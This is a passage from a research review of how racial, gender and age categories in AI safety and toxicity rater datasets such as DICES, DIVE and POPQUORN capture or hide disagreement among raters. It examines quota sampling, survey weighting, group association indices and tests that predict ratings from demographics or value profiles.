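*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examines how researchers justify their racial categories in 60 papers from a leading fairness conference. Few papers explained how the categories were chosen, and even fewer defended the choice. Some used more than one idea of race in the same analysis. The categories often followed legal ones, but computer science habits also shaped them, including a preference for data that was already available.

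Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that unclear categories can lead to datasets that represent some groups badly and models that work badly for them. She proposes a standard documentation sheet on which developers would record why they chose each category and how people came to be in it. For POPQUORN, the sheet would have to describe both the categories Prolific used to recruit raters and the ones Pei and Jurgens used to report on them. Better documentation would show which groups a comparison had left out, though it wouldn't add any raters.

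### A matched sample with different opinions

Even a pool that fills every quota can differ from the population in its opinions. Pauketat and colleagues gave their 1,510 Prolific participants and the 1,099 people in the Ipsos sample the same survey about AI, called AIMS. Its questions include whether AI systems could have minds, whether people should treat them with moral concern, and how threatening they seem. The Prolific sample was close to census figures on age and sex, and roughly matched them on race and region. After the researchers weighted both samples to census figures, the answers still differed significantly on 82% of the items. In the Ipsos sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% in the Prolific sample.

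With samples of this size, a gap of about four percentage points on a yes-or-no question is statistically significant. The 82% therefore includes some modest differences, though a nine-point gap on a proposed ban could easily matter to a policymaker.

The two samples also differed on traits that Prolific had not matched. The Prolific sample was more liberal on average, and 36% of its members were not religious, compared with 22% of the Ipsos sample. Only 0.7% of the Prolific sample had not finished high school, compared with 10.4% of the Ipsos sample, and 64% said they had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29%.

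Quotas leave such differences in place because they fix how many people from each demographic group take part, but not which ones. Suppose 70% of the women in one age band are religious, and 60% of the religious women object to a chatbot's reply, compared with 20% of the non-religious women. Overall, 48% of the women in that age band object. If the non-religious women are twice as likely to join the platform, they make up 46% of the platform's members in that age band instead of 30%, and only 41.5% of those members object. A sample can therefore fill its quota exactly and still give a figure 6.5 percentage points too low. Recruiting more women from the same platform would not help, because they would have the same mix of beliefs.

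If religion were the only trait involved, an analyst who knew each woman's religion could correct the error by giving religious women more weight. Pauketat and colleagues checked how far such corrections could explain the AIMS results. They used the Oaxaca–Blinder method, which splits the gap between two samples' averages into the part that their different compositions would produce if people with the same traits answered alike, and the remainder. Their model included age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI.

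Sample composition explained 4.3% of the gap between the Ipsos and Prolific samples in moral concern about AI. On whether AI has a mind, the Ipsos sample averaged 45.6 and the Prolific sample 40.6, but the Prolific participants' traits predicted an average about 2.2 points higher than the Ipsos sample's. Adjusting for those traits would therefore widen the gap from 5 points to about 7. Composition never explained more than 7.6% of the gap on any of the six measures, and on four of them it predicted a gap in the opposite direction from the one observed.

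Something else must separate the two samples, such as a trait the survey didn't measure or a combination of several traits. Some of the difference may come from how carefully people answered. The Ipsos sample matches the census better, but it also came from survey panels, so it isn't a perfect record of what Americans think.

Tang and colleagues got more encouraging results on questions about online privacy and security. They compared 800 people from a Prolific representative sample with 4,272 from a high-quality Pew Research Center panel. The two groups' answers were generally similar on experiences, perceptions and beliefs, but very different on factual knowledge and social media use. A second Prolific sample, balanced only on gender, was also generally representative on those first three topics, so the extra quotas for age and ethnicity may have made little difference.

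The two studies suggest that how well a platform represents the public depends heavily on the subject. People who take online studies also live somewhat differently from other Americans. *The Daily Lives of Crowdsourced U.S. Respondents* (Rinderknecht, Doan and Sayer, 2025) compared time diaries and found that people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's platform for online piecework, did less housework than respondents to a national survey. Habits like these could influence how someone judges advice about family duties, and demographic quotas would not reveal that influence.

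### Where the targets come from

Quotas for race and ethnicity are nearly always based on official counts. Prolific calculates the size of its 50 cells from census data, and Kirk and colleagues used Census Bureau tables to trim their US sample. Any quirk in the official figures therefore carries over into the rater pool. The official multiracial count nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2020, largely because the Bureau changed its methods, so Prolific's "Mixed" group is especially sensitive to such quirks.

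Survey weights depend on the same figures. In the simplest method, a person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Hispanic people were 19% of the population and 8% of the AIMS Prolific sample, so each Hispanic person's answer would count about 2.4 times. If the official share were 15%, it would count about 1.9 times. Weighting assumes that the Hispanic people who joined Prolific think like those who didn't, and it magnifies the error if they don't. It also can't make up for groups missing from the sample, such as Asian women aged 45 to 54 in PRISM's US sample.

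Survey firms have therefore opposed the September 2026 proposal to drop race and ethnicity from the census. The Insights Association told the US Commerce Secretary in August that the change would bring "significant costs and huge risk" to the many other industries that rely on the firms' work. The firms have a commercial interest in free government data, and they would still have some of it under the proposal, including the American Community Survey figures that Pauketat and colleagues used for their weights.

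National quotas for race would therefore probably lose accuracy only gradually. Quotas for religion and politics would be unaffected, because the census has never supplied targets for either.

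## Group comparisons: the disagreements that categories have revealed

A few research teams have built datasets specifically to compare groups of raters. They chose their categories in advance, recruited people to fill them, and collected far more than the usual three to five ratings per item. If demographic categories can reveal value disagreements, these studies are the most likely to show it.

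### DICES: everyone rates everything

Google's DICES dataset contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions. In the larger one, 173 raters from India and the United States judged 990 conversations. Each person rated only some of them, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. In the smaller one, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations, so if one group is stricter than another, it can't be because its members were given less safe conversations.

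For the smaller set, the researchers planned to recruit ten people for each of 12 groups, formed by crossing three generations with four ethnic groups: Asian, Black, Latine (a gender-neutral form of Latino) and White. They later removed 19 people for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. That left 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 25 White and 13 multiracial raters.

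The survey form was much more detailed than these five groups. It had separate boxes for MENA, East or Southeast Asian, Indian subcontinent, Native American and Pacific Islander raters, and it offered "Nonbinary" as a gender. Aroyo and colleagues say they limited the categories to save recruitment time, keep the analysis simple and increase statistical power. The merging is at least partly reversible, because the TensorFlow documentation lists a separate field with each rater's original answer on race. *SimBench* (2025), a later benchmark that compares language models with people, leaves out race and groups the raters in the larger set only by country, age, gender and education.

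Raters in the smaller set answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "Yes" made their overall verdict "unsafe". About 60% of verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The single-"Yes" rule hides some disagreement, because a rater who objects to a slur and one who objects to a political opinion give the same verdict. It also magnifies the effect of carelessness. A rater with a 2% chance of ticking "Yes" by mistake on each question would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

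Google's own safety experts also judged the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts marked 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. One of the largest divisions in the data may therefore be between people who write safety rules professionally and people who don't, which a form about race, gender and age can't capture.

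### The lynching tree

The clearest example of a racial difference is a conversation that introduces the analysis in *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024). Someone suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Unsafe ratings came from 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters.

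The reply would have passed as safe with an all-White pool. In a pool of only Black and White raters, a majority would call it unsafe only if more than about 41% of the raters were Black, which is far above the Black share of the US population. A team using an ordinary rater pool and a majority vote could easily have missed the problem.

There were only 23 Black and 25 White raters, so the margin of error on the 34-point gap is about 27 points. The researchers also picked this conversation as an illustration, and it is probably more divisive than most. Race explains about 11% of the variance in these 48 people's verdicts, while randomly shuffled race labels would explain about 2% on average. The other 89% is disagreement within the two groups.

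*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a longer preprint of the same work, suggests that generations of racist violence have made Black raters more sensitive to lynching. That seems very plausible, though the ratings can't confirm it. Some raters may have missed the reference or read the reply as a meaningless stock phrase, which would be differences in interpretation rather than in values.

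### A model that keeps track of people

Homan and colleagues combined both DICES sets to look for patterns across all the conversations. The combined set contained 1,340 conversations and 101,286 ratings from 252 people, whom the researchers sorted into eight racial or ethnic groups.

The analysis used a multilevel model, which treats a rater's tendency to call a reply unsafe as the sum of an overall average, an amount for how strict the rater is, an amount for how alarming the conversation is, and adjustments for the rater's race, gender, age and education. The model estimates these amounts together and treats the remaining variation as chance. Including an amount for each rater keeps one person's 350 verdicts from counting as 350 independent opinions.

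Homan and colleagues then added interactions, which are extra adjustments for combinations of traits. Without them, the model assumes that being a woman changes the ratings by the same amount in every ethnic group. The published estimates show why that assumption fails. Higher numbers mean a stronger tendency to call a reply unsafe, and White men are the zero point:

| Raters | How the estimate adds up | Total |
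|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.20 for women | 0.20 |
| East Asian men | −0.01 for East Asian raters | −0.01 |
| East Asian women | −0.01 + 0.20 − 0.78 for the combination | −0.59 |
| South Asian men | 0.23 for South Asian raters | 0.23 |
| South Asian women | 0.23 + 0.20 + 0.50 for the combination | 0.93 |

East Asian women were more lenient than White men, and South Asian women were much stricter. Putting all Asian women in one category would partly cancel out these differences. The evidence is stronger for East Asian women, whose extra adjustment has a 95% interval from −1.46 to −0.13. The interval for South Asian women, −0.07 to 1.08, just includes zero.

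Homan and colleagues go too far in concluding that the effects of race "only emerge" in combination with other factors. In the preprint's simpler model, without interactions, South Asian and Indigenous raters were clearly stricter than White raters, and East Asian raters were clearly more lenient. Adding interactions changes what the plain race estimates mean. The notes in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* list the model's reference classes as men, White raters, the first phase of data collection and a college degree, so the plain estimate for South Asian raters describes only college-educated South Asian men in that phase, not South Asian raters as a whole.

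The South Asian group contains 92 raters from India and only five from the United States, according to the published paper. (The table of raters lists 46 South Asians and another 44 people who didn't report a race.) The model has no separate term for country, and the researchers say their race variable mixes race, ethnicity and nationality. A finding about South Asian women is therefore mostly about women in India. The researchers add that these women disagreed most with other raters on conversations where they may have lacked the cultural context, so some of the disagreement may come from misreading.

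The same problem undermines one of the preprint's most dramatic results, that South Asian raters were nearly six times less likely to call a conversation safe in the third phase than in the first. The third phase recruited only in the United States, so this result compares at most five Americans with a group almost entirely in India. The preprint also treats the third phase's conversations as more harmful, while the published version says they were less harmful on average.

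One of the study's firmest findings was that younger raters called more replies unsafe. The pattern reversed on the lynching reply, which 67% of the oldest generation called unsafe, compared with 55% of the youngest.

Some of the most striking estimates come from very small groups. Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call a conversation unsafe, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and there were only ten Indigenous raters in total. The largest plain estimate for any racial group, 1.02, was for "Other", and its interval also includes no difference, though narrowly. That group had seven people: four MENA raters, two who declined to give a race, and one who chose "Other". Homan and colleagues had a good reason to merge them, which was to protect their anonymity, but nobody can tell whether the four MENA raters were the strict ones.

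Race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection together accounted for 28.1% of the variation in the model. Adding interactions raised this only to 29.7%, although they can matter a great deal for one group, such as East Asian women. Both figures include differences between phases, so they aren't purely demographic. Each phase used mostly different people, and the third also used a new set of conversations.

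### Agreement inside and outside a group

A group can have distinctive views without being stricter or more lenient on average. Suppose two groups each flag 30 out of 100 replies, but not the same 30. Their average ratings are identical even though they disagree about 60 replies. To detect patterns like this, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, proposed the group association index:

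group association index = agreement inside the group / agreement between members and outsiders

The agreement score measures how much less often people disagree than they would by chance. Suppose raters call half of all replies unsafe, so two people answering at random would disagree 50% of the time. If members of a group disagree with each other on 30% of replies, their agreement score is 1 − 0.30/0.50, or 0.40. If they disagree with outsiders on 35%, that score is 1 − 0.35/0.50, or 0.30. The index is the first score divided by the second, 0.40/0.30, or 1.33.

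An index of 1 means members of a group agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. A higher index means they agree more with each other. A lower one means they agree more with outsiders, which suggests the label combines people with different views. To see whether an index could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the index.

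In the smaller DICES set, neither gender nor age had a significant index by itself, and among the racial groups only Latine raters did, at 1.14. Combining race and gender produced larger values:

| Group | Raters | Agreement inside | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
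| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by almost three to one. White women were much more divided, so analyzing White raters as a single group gives an unremarkable index of 0.91. This is probably the best evidence in DICES for using intersectional groups, but it rests on nine men and sixteen women. White men were also the only group whose result remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

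The index can make small differences look large when agreement is low both within and between groups. If chance disagreement is about 50%, White men disagreed with each other on roughly 39% of conversations and with everyone else on 41%. That two-point difference gives an index of 1.26.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also applied the index to D3, a dataset in which 4,309 people from eight world regions rated how offensive social media posts were. Region mattered more here, with indices of 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America. Women and men both had indices close to 1. The 41 people who gave another gender had an index of 2.17, one of the highest in the study, although it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A form with only two genders would have hidden this group, less than 1% of the pool, among the women and men.

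For DICES, the researchers suggest that recruiting across race and gender is crucial, while age may matter less. But they didn't calculate the index for combinations of race and age, because some of those groups were too small. The plan called for ten White Millennials, but the final pool had two.

### DIVE: thirty groups of equal size

A later Google dataset, DIVE (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025, *Whose View of Safety?*), had enough people to test those combinations. The researchers recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 groups, formed by crossing two genders, three generations and five ethnicities, and 637 raters remained after quality checks. The dataset has 1,000 pairs, each made up of a written prompt and the image an AI system generated from it. Each rater saw about 50 pairs and scored how harmful each one was to them and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The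 researchers favoured pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed, so DIVE probably contains more disagreement than a random set of pairs would.

Black raters gave higher scores than White raters for harm to themselves. A random score from a Black rater had a 0.57 probability of being higher than one from a White rater, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. The generational difference is statistically significant but too small to matter.

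We can convert these probabilities into a share of variance by assuming that the scores in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread. The gap between the averages, d, measured in standard deviations, is then:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.57) ≈ 0.25

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. For two groups of equal size, the share of variance captured is:

d² / (d² + 4) ≈ 0.015

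Being Black or White accounts for about 1.5% of the variance in these two groups' scores, and gender accounts for about 0.8% in the whole pool. Both figures are rough because the real scores weren't normally distributed and many were zero. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 4. If the standard deviation was about 1.3, the gap between them would account for 2.7% of the variance instead, which is still small.

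The gaps shrank when raters estimated how harmful *other people* would find an image. The probability fell from 0.57 to 0.53 for Black and White raters, and from 0.55 to 0.52 for women and men. This may be because the groups have similar ideas of what offends people in general but differ in what offends them personally. Researchers who asked only about harm in general would have missed much of the difference.

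The 1.5% is also an average over 1,000 images, and it leaves out any disagreement about which images are harmful. This is where the group association index helps. For all Black raters it was 1.12, and for the youngest generation of all ethnicities it was 1.04. Combining the two gives a very different picture:

| Black raters, by age | Agreement inside | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
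| 18 to 27 | 0.326 | 0.235 | 1.38 |
| 28 to 43 | 0.307 | 0.237 | 1.29 |
| 44 and over | 0.241 | 0.226 | 1.06 |

In DIVE, younger Black raters agreed with each other noticeably more than with everyone else, while older Black raters hardly did. Rastogi and colleagues reported indices for 31 groups that combine two traits, and only those for the two younger groups of Black raters remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Both groups combine race and age, a pairing that DICES had too few raters per group to test. DIVE shows that the missing test was worth doing, but it doesn't prove that DICES missed the same pattern, because judging images is a different task.

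These differences can also change safety verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated an ordinary evaluation 100 times, each time drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then comparing the two average scores with a safety threshold. Of the 450 pairs about bias, the South Asian, Latine and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the rest of the pool would probably have passed. That is about 6%, which a developer who looked only at the 1.5% would have little reason to expect.

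The researchers chose the 30 groups partly by whom they could recruit. They used two genders, which they call a "pragmatic decision", because they needed to recruit equal numbers for every group on Prolific. They based the ethnic groups on earlier work and on Prolific's categories, some of which they merged. "East Asian" combines Prolific's Middle Eastern and East Asian members, and "South Asian" combines its South Asian and Southeast Asian ones.

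DIVE counts a Lebanese rater and a Japanese rater as the same ethnicity. The merged East Asian group had the lowest index of the five, 0.98, and its members aged 44 and over had an index of 0.83. East Asian raters may disagree with each other a lot, or the merged groups may have different views, and we can't tell which from the merged label. Even if MENA raters were as cohesive as young Black raters, the published results wouldn't show it.

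### What these studies could still miss

All four of the earlier reasons for a disagreement to go unseen apply here, though not equally to every study:

| Study | Never asked | Merged | Too few people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Religion, politics | Detailed ethnic answers into five groups | Some combinations of race and age |
| Homan and colleagues | Religion, politics | MENA raters into "Other", several Indigenous peoples into one group | Indigenous, multiracial and "Other" raters |
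| Prabhakaran and colleagues, D3 analysis | Only region, age and gender compared | Many countries into eight regions | People who were neither women nor men |
| DIVE | Only gender, age and ethnicity compared | MENA with East Asian raters | About 21 people in each three-trait group |

The DICES form also asked raters about their sexual orientation, disability and whether they were transgender, but the released data has no fields for the answers, so researchers can't use it to compare ratings by those traits.

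Recruitment rules can also exclude people before a study sorts them into categories. DIVE accepted only raters with at least a technical or community college education, so it can't show how people with less schooling would judge the images. It also accepted only people who had agreed to see harmful content. If the people most upset by such images tend to refuse, every group in DIVE will look more tolerant than it is.

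The table leaves out disagreements that cut across the categories, because they could affect all of these studies. Even among the youngest Black raters in DIVE, the most cohesive group, the agreement score was only 0.326, which means they disagreed with each other about two thirds as much as they would have by chance. Some of that disagreement surely comes from carelessness or confusion about the images, but some may come from differences in values among people of the same age and ethnicity. An index close to 1 doesn't rule out such differences either, because if every group splits in the same way over sexual images, members will disagree with each other just as often as with outsiders.

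Attempts to remove careless raters can make rare convictions harder to see. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 people, using an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters as one warning sign. They checked each case by hand before removing anyone, which reduces the risk of excluding sincere raters. But a conscientious person with rare convictions can give ratings that look much like random clicking, especially if nobody asks for reasons.

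DIVE let raters explain their ratings, and it contains 5,372 written comments that could help distinguish a moral objection from a misunderstood image. Rastogi and colleagues also suggest testing whether value profiles, which describe what a person values, predict ratings better than age, gender and ethnicity do. Other researchers have already tried value profiles on DICES.

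## Prediction tests: how much disagreement the categories leave unexplained

Another way to judge demographic categories is to test how well they predict an individual rater's answers. Researchers hide some of each rater's answers and have a model predict them, first from the text alone and then with information about the rater added. That information may be the rater's age, gender and ethnicity, some of the rater's other answers, or a value profile, which is a short written description of what the rater seems to care about. If demographic categories capture most of what divides raters, adding them should make the predictions much more accurate.

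### What a clue is worth

The model gives each possible answer a probability. Its loss on a hidden answer is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot and a confident right one almost nothing. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measure a clue by how far it lowers the average loss on answers that the model never saw in training:

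predictive information = average test loss without the clue − average test loss with the clue

Two groups of equal size might differ on a value that determines which of two answers a rater gives, with 70% holding it in one group and 30% in the other. Without group labels, a model can do no better than assign each answer a probability of 50%, for a log loss of 1 bit. With the labels, it can assign 70% to the more likely answer in each group, which lowers the average loss to 0.88 bits. The group label therefore reduces the loss by 0.12 bits, while data on the value itself would reduce it by the full bit. If the split were 60/40, the label would reduce the loss by only 0.03 bits.

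The measure also depends on the model, because information that the model can't use gets a low score. On DICES, the chatbot-safety dataset, value profiles written by two smaller models did not significantly improve predictions, but profiles that a larger model wrote from the same kind of ratings did. A low score for demographics could likewise mean that the model failed to use them.

### Value profiles against demographics

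Sorensen and colleagues trained their models on half the raters in each of six datasets and tested them on the other half, repeating this for five random splits. For each rater, one language model read some of the rater's answers and wrote a value profile, and a second model used the profile to predict the rater's other answers. The researchers also trained separate versions of the second model to predict from demographics, from the rater's raw answers, or from the question alone.

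Four of the datasets were large enough for firm comparisons. One was OpinionQA, which has about 10,000 people's answers to 77 questions from a US opinion survey. The others were the larger DICES set, a sample of Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, and ValuePrism, a collection of moral judgments with no rater demographics because its "raters" are individual values, rights and duties.

A rater's past answers were the best predictor of their other answers on all four datasets. Value profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the information in those past answers. Demographics generally added a small, statistically insignificant amount of information, even when the model received every recorded trait. On OpinionQA, however, demographics predicted answers better than the value profiles did, because political affiliation was such a strong predictor.

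PRISM, in which people choose between chatbot replies, was the dataset closest to reward-model training, but it gave some of the weakest evidence. Although its form recorded 20 demographic variables, Sorensen and colleagues had only about 8,000 usable choices from it, and the results varied too much from run to run for a firm comparison.

Past answers have an obvious advantage over demographic categories in predicting ratings, because someone who called 19 of the last 20 replies unsafe will probably object to the next one too, whatever the reason. The share of variance that the categories capture doesn't show whether the remaining disagreement within groups is mostly random clicking. If it were, past answers wouldn't improve the predictions either. They do, so raters differ from each other in stable ways that the recorded categories mostly miss.

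### Sorting raters by profile

Sorensen and colleagues then used the profiles to sort raters into groups. They drew 100 profiles at random and had the model predict the ratings under each. To form two groups, the algorithm searches for the pair of profiles that gives the lowest total loss when each rater is assigned to the one that fits better. It does the same for four or eight groups. The raters don't need to have judged any of the same items.

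On DICES, two groups kept 60% of the information in raters' past answers. They predicted ratings better than country, the best single demographic grouping in that dataset. With four groups, each drew almost evenly from every recorded demographic category. On OpinionQA, two groups kept 51%, and the groups largely followed US political divisions even though the algorithm had no access to anyone's demographics. One group consisted mostly of self-described liberals and another almost entirely of conservatives.

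(The 60% is a share of what past answers can predict. It doesn't mean that two groups explain 60% of all disagreement.)

It is less clear that the DICES groups differ in their values. One of the two profiles lists "High tolerance for offensive language" and the other "Sensitivity to potential harm", which nearly amounts to calling some raters lenient and others strict. A rater may be strict because of a conviction about harm, or because they read the word "unsafe" more broadly or are quicker to tick a box. Finer views, such as that context and intent matter, appear only with four groups.

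Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that different values could produce the same ratings, and that the model writing the profile may guess among them. They checked that the predictions follow the wording of the profiles. For example, a profile stressing individual liberty makes the model much more likely to predict that someone will call refusing a vaccine moral. When they gave another model two profiles and two sets of predictions, it matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. These checks show that the content of the profiles affects the model's predictions, but not that the raters would agree with how the profiles describe them.

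### The variance that personal traits explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, had already found low figures by a simpler method. They fitted regressions to ten sets of ratings, in which "persona variables" (demographics and, in some datasets, attitudes and behaviour) explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. By comparison, similar variables explained 71.9% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

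Those percentages include variation between texts, such as the difference between an obvious insult and a recipe. If we remove it, what remains is disagreement about the same text, and persona variables explain a larger share of that:

| Task | Persona variables | Share of all variance | Share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 14% |
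| Social acceptability of behaviour, mostly US raters | Demographics | 9.7% | 15% |
| Social bias in posts | Demographics | 3.1% | 11% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 2.9% | 4% |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social acceptability, volunteers from 87 countries | Demographics | 0.5% | 1% |

The corrected figures are rough, but the correction matters most where the texts differ most. On the social bias task, demographics explain 3.1% of the total variance, but the posts themselves account for almost three quarters of it, so demographics explain a larger share of the disagreement between raters. Hu and Collier also call their regression a weak baseline because it ignores combinations of traits. Even after the correction, at least 85% of the disagreement in these datasets remains unexplained, and it may come from unrecorded beliefs and experiences as well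 as from error.

Describing the rater's traits to language models improved predictions only modestly. The descriptions helped most, but not by much, on texts where many raters disagreed.

### A profile that works like a name tag

In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographic information improves a model's predictions when the model is already trained on each rater's own ratings. Their model processed each comment with a shared language model, then with a separate final layer for each rater, trained on that person's ratings. They added a layer between the two that was shared by all raters in the same demographic group, testing gender, age, education and sexual orientation separately.

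None of the group layers produced a significant gain. On a scale up to 100, the model scored 68.0 for men without a gender layer, 67.7 with it, and 67.6 when the researchers shuffled people's genders. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. But the test was demanding, because the group label had to improve a model that had already learned from each person's own ratings. A trait that adds nothing in this test can still help predict the ratings of someone whose own ratings aren't available.

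The follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), tested whether demographics could work as that first guess. It trained the language model Llama 3 on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans from five datasets, including DICES. Some versions of the model received the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, others with an arbitrary ID number, and others with both.

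Demographics improved the predictions on all five tasks when the test used new texts but familiar raters. Rater ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the IDs made no real difference. Demographics hardly helped when the test used new raters.

The researchers explained this by separating raters with a unique combination of traits from those who shared theirs with others. Nearly all the gain came from the unique raters. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, the model can use her description to identify her and learn her personal habits, without learning anything that would help it predict another Hispanic woman's ratings.

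Adding demographic questions can improve predictions because the answers identify individual raters. With enough questions, every rater has a unique set of answers, so a fair test needs raters who were not used to fit the model.

### Studies in which demographics help

Several recent models seem to benefit from demographic information. Tahaei and Bergler (2025) improved the classification of sexist posts by adding it, especially where raters disagreed. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) used only group membership to improve predictions of how groups judge toxic comments.

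*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge, a model called DiADEM that learns a weight for each demographic trait while predicting who will disagree and about which items. It gave race and age the largest weights on both DICES and a dataset of political offence. Its predictions of how much raters would disagree about each DICES conversation correlated at 0.75 with the actual disagreement.

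These results don't contradict the finding that DICES raters divide along lines unrelated to demographics. The weights only rank the recorded traits by how much they affect the model's predictions, and one trait has to rank first even if all of them are weak. The correlation measures how well the whole model identifies divisive conversations, and much of that accuracy could come from the text, since a joke about lynching, for example, can be recognized as divisive without any information about the raters.

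A 2025 model supports this reading. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a network of specialised parts, called experts, and a router that chooses two or three of them for each prediction based on the text, the rater's identity and the rater's demographics. They also ran a regression to see which traits predicted ratings in five datasets. On DICES, race came first and age second, just as in DiADEM. Yet DICES had the weakest demographic signal of the five, with a coefficient of 0.56 for race, compared with top coefficients of 1.35 to 2.53 elsewhere. (Its three-point scale may account for some of the gap, since the others had five points.)

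The network did best where raters disagreed most and demographics were more informative. It beat every rival model for every demographic group on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, but a fine-tuned language model did better on DICES. In four of the five tests, most of the raters were also in the training data, so the network's success there may depend a good deal on the identity information. The toxicity result is harder to explain this way, because only 40% of those raters were also in the training data.

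Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, looked for the conditions that produce these different results. They split a hate speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 random ways, always testing on new comments and new raters, and measured how much adding demographics helped each time. It tended to help more when raters mostly agreed on the training comments and disagreed on the test comments, probably because a model can learn how groups differ only from fairly clean examples and can use that knowledge only where the text leaves the rating in doubt.

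Adding raters' demographics improved predictions only slightly, even under good conditions. One score in the study is the chance that a model ranks a random "hateful" rating above a random "not hateful" one. On a favourable division of the data, real demographics raised this score from 64.7% to 66.0%, while shuffled demographics lowered it to 64.5%. On an unfavourable division, the same method changed the score by 0.01 points.

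The rating scale also affected the results. When Cai and Zafarani removed the middle option, "unclear", measured disagreement on the typical comment fell by more than 90%, and disagreement on the test comments no longer predicted whether demographics would help. A yes-or-no form can therefore make a category look useless by discarding the hesitant answers on which groups differ.

They found larger gains on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, where demographics added 7.5 points with one small language model, compared with 0.6 on the hate speech data. Cai and Zafarani attribute the difference partly to POPQUORN's many divisive comments. But the POPQUORN test reused the same 262 raters, and Xu and colleagues count 177 combinations of traits among them, or about one for every 1.5 people. Using those combinations to identify individual raters would produce the same pattern.

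| Study | Raters in the test | What demographics had to improve on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023 | Familiar | A model of each rater | No significant gain |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Familiar | Text alone | Gain, mostly for raters with unique profiles |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | New | Text alone | Almost none |
| Sorensen and colleagues | New | Text alone | Small, except on US political opinions |
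| Cai and Zafarani, hate speech | New | Text alone | Small, mainly on disputed comments |
| Cai and Zafarani, POPQUORN | Familiar | Text alone | Larger with some models, negative with others |

Most of the conflict disappears once we separate familiar raters from new ones. The remaining effect is small, grows on disputed items, and depends on the task.

### Effects that depend on the text

If a category matters only for certain texts, researchers have to look at raters and texts together. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) did this for four datasets of harmful language, testing up to 5,264 possible effects at once. These included rater traits, more than 300 features of the texts, and combinations of the two. The analysis pushed small or uncertain effects towards zero, so only fairly clear ones remained.

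On POPQUORN and the hate speech dataset that Cai and Zafarani used, no rater trait remained predictive by itself, but some combinations did. On POPQUORN, hateful words in a comment had little effect on younger raters' scores, but the effect grew with rater age. On the hate speech data, older raters gave lower scores than younger ones among the most conservative raters, and higher scores among the most liberal. An analyst who compared only age groups could have missed this difference because the two patterns could cancel out in the average.

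Pei and Jurgens had reported effects of age and other traits in POPQUORN, and Maurer and colleagues think their own results may differ because of their statistical model. Like Homan and colleagues' model, but unlike the earlier analysis, it gave each rater a personal level of strictness, so one harsh older rater could not be mistaken for a pattern among older people.

The researchers also split the raters in D3, the dataset covering eight world regions, into two random halves with similar demographics. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves. The effect of "care", a moral questionnaire score for how much a person values protecting others from harm, was one of them. This is one of the few direct signs in these studies that a value, and not just strictness or background, is associated with a difference in ratings.

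In Kumar and colleagues' ratings, the two traits that remained predictive in every sample were whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought the site should remove it. These traits hardly explain the disagreement, because someone who wants a comment removed will usually call it toxic, and the two answers may express the same judgment.

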